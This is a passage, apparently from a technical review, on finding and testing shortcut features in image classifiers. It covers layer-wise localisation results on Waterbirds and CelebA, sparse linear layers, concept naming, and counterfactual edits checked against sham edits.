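Several repair methods need to know which images contain the cue. Delzer and Bender therefore ran them once with the true labels and once with labels from relevance clustering. They found that the clustering performed poorly when the cue was complex or the imbalance severe. It works well on easy cases, such as a set of handwritten digits where half of the zeros were red and everything else was white. There, the zeros formed two clear clusters, one for colour and one for shape. Gender in a portrait is harder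 because it involves hair, make-up, eyebrows and the shape of the chin, so the relevance maps have no single feature in common.

Methods based on explanations generally repaired the networks better than the others. The most consistent was counterfactual knowledge distillation, in which a teacher judges edited images, as in Bender and Morik's repair procedure. It needs no labels for the cue, but it needs a teacher that isn't misled by it. Bender helped develop this method, so a comparison by an independent team would be valuable.

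### Where in the network to look

Anyone searching for a shortcut direction also has to choose a layer. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much each part of a network contributes to a planted shortcut. They divided networks into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data, where the cue was unrelated to the class, and others on skewed data, where the cue nearly always matched the class. They trained all the blocks at the same time, so each could adapt to its neighbours.

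The table shows results for ResNet-18. The second and third columns give errors on clean test images after fully clean and fully skewed training. The remaining columns show how much of the error added by skewed training disappears when the first block, then the first two, and so on, train on clean data while the later blocks train on skewed data.

| Planted cue | Error, clean training | Error, skewed training | Blocks 1–3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
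|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark on small photographs | 4.3% | 25.3% | 39% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Background in Waterbirds | 2.1% | 18.2% | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Gender in CelebA | 5.9% | 19.4% | 7% | 23% | 65% | 6% |

Most of the harm from the watermark came through earlier blocks than most of the harm from gender. The other three architectures showed the same difference, so searching at one fixed layer may work for one cue and miss another. No single block accounted for the whole effect.

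Training only the last block, the final linear layer, on skewed Waterbirds images added almost no error. When that layer alone trained on clean images and everything before it trained on skewed ones, about a third of the error added by skewed training remained. By that measure, the error would fall from 18.2% to about 7.5%. The earlier layers had therefore lost some information about the birds, or at least made it harder to use, but most of it was still available.

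The first of these results seems to conflict with Darbinyan and colleagues' finding that linear probes fitted to skewed Waterbirds images relied heavily on the background. The networks' training may explain the difference. Darbinyan and colleagues used a ResNet-50 that had never trained on the task. In Tsoy and Konstantinov's experiment, the earlier blocks had trained on images where only the bird mattered, so they probably represented the bird much more strongly than the background.

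### A cue spread over several directions

Most searches return a ranked list, and inspecting only the top few entries can miss much of what the network uses. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021) illustrates this with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose last layer combines 2,048 features. The network's accuracy was 74.0% with all the features, 58.5% with only the ten highest-weighted features for each class, and 55.2% with all the features except those ten. A researcher who found a shortcut among the top ten and removed it might therefore leave most of it in place.

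Wong and colleagues replaced a classifier's last layer with one that penalises the use of many features. The new layer had an accuracy of 72.2%, which fell to 10.8% when its top ten features were removed, so a short list of features describes most of what the classifier does. However, the new layer is a different classifier, so any shortcut found in it has to be checked in the original.

In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) look for several directions at once. They collect images that the classifier gives the same label, some correctly and some incorrectly. They then learn a small set of vectors such that projecting an image's activation onto their span preserves that label. The idea is that landbirds and the waterbirds mistaken for them share something that leads to the label "landbird", and it can't be the type of bird.

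A space that contains the classifier's own weights preserves every answer, including the part that depends on the bird, so preserving the answers isn't enough to identify a shortcut. The training procedure partly deals with this by rewarding confident answers. In the two-number example, with a readout that adds the two numbers, a typical waterbird on land is at (1, −3), so its readout is −2, which means "landbird". Keeping only the background removes the bird's +1 and changes the readout to −3, a more confident mistake. But the readout for a typical landbird on land goes from −4 to −3, which is less confident. The search therefore favours the background only if the mistakes are weighted heavily enough relative to the correct answers.

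The number of vectors is also a choice. With too few, the space misses part of the cue, and with too many, it includes information about the target. Vitry and colleagues mention the same danger for their concept vectors, because removing a vector that mixes cue and target damages both.

### Harmless concepts and misleading names

A concept can accompany a known cue without being a shortcut. Vitry and colleagues tested whether each concept's presence was statistically related to the background in Waterbirds. The relationship was significant for 97.7% of the flagged concepts, but also for 79.0% of the comparisons with other concepts, so significance alone hardly distinguishes them. The strength of the relationship is more informative. Among significant cases, it averaged 0.39 for flagged concepts and 0.15 for the others, on a scale from 0 to 1. On CelebA, the averages were much closer, at 0.16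 and 0.12.

Their threshold of 0.55 also needs caution, because they chose it partly by checking which scores corresponded to backgrounds in Waterbirds. The method's success on that dataset therefore depends partly on already knowing the cue. They report that no concept scored above 0.7 in networks trained on digits whose colour was uninformative, but some concepts could still have scored between 0.55 and 0.7 without any colour shortcut. Running the whole search first on a network known to have no shortcut would show how many concepts it flags falsely.

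Naming a concept introduces another error, because a researcher who expects a background shortcut will tend to see backgrounds in ambiguous patches. To reduce this bias, Vitry and colleagues had an image classifier suggest labels. For the landbird shortcut it suggested "bamboo", which matches the planted backgrounds. For the waterbird shortcut it suggested "wave" and "sea", but also "blue whale". For blond hair in CelebA, the labels were all variations on "hair". The researchers believe that this concept follows hair length and shape, which would make it a stand-in for gender. But hair colour is the target, and the label "hair" could refer to colour as well as to length and shape.

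A good name should let people predict how the model will respond to new images. Wong and colleagues ran a similar test by showing people five features that a classifier used for an unnamed class and asking which of three new images best matched that class. People's choices matched the classifier's 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% expected from guessing. To test a proposed shortcut direction, one could ask people who don't know the planted or suspected cue to name the direction, then ask others to use only that name to sort unseen images into high and low projections.

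### Turning a proposal into a test

A cluster or a phrase can supply the labels needed to compute a direction. The averages for each label should be compared within a single class. In the two-number example, waterbirds on water average (1, 3) and waterbirds on land average (1, −3), so the difference is (0, 6), which points exactly along the background direction. If the researcher instead pools both classes when bird and background agree in 95% of images, the averages for water and land are (0.9, 3) and (−0.9, −3), and the difference of (1.8, 6) also has a bird component.

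The name then has to become a claim about a particular change to an image, with a sham edit that would have no effect if the claim is right:

| Search result | Claim to test | Edit | Sham edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance clusters around a corner tag | The tag raises the "horse" score | Paste the tag onto photographs of cars | Paste a patch of the same size without text |
| The phrase "firemen" | Firemen raise the "fire truck" score when no truck is present | Dress a bystander as a fireman | Dress the same bystander as a postman |
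| Patches labelled "bamboo" | Bamboo raises the "landbird" score | Replace a lake with bamboo | Replace the lake with another lake |
| A concept labelled "hair" | Long hair raises the "blond" score | Lengthen dark hair without changing its colour | Redraw the hair at its original length |

The researcher should run these tests on images that were not used in the search, because the top entry in a long ranked list looks strong partly by chance. It also helps to write down the expected sign and rough size of the change in both the projection and the readout before making the edits.

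If the edit has no effect, the name may be wrong even though the direction follows a real cue. Pasting in a source tag in a different font would show whether the horse classifier depends on those exact letters or on any text in the corner. For the "bamboo" patches, the researcher could try broadleaf forest, then bare ground tinted green, to see whether the direction follows the plant, the texture of leaves or only the colour.
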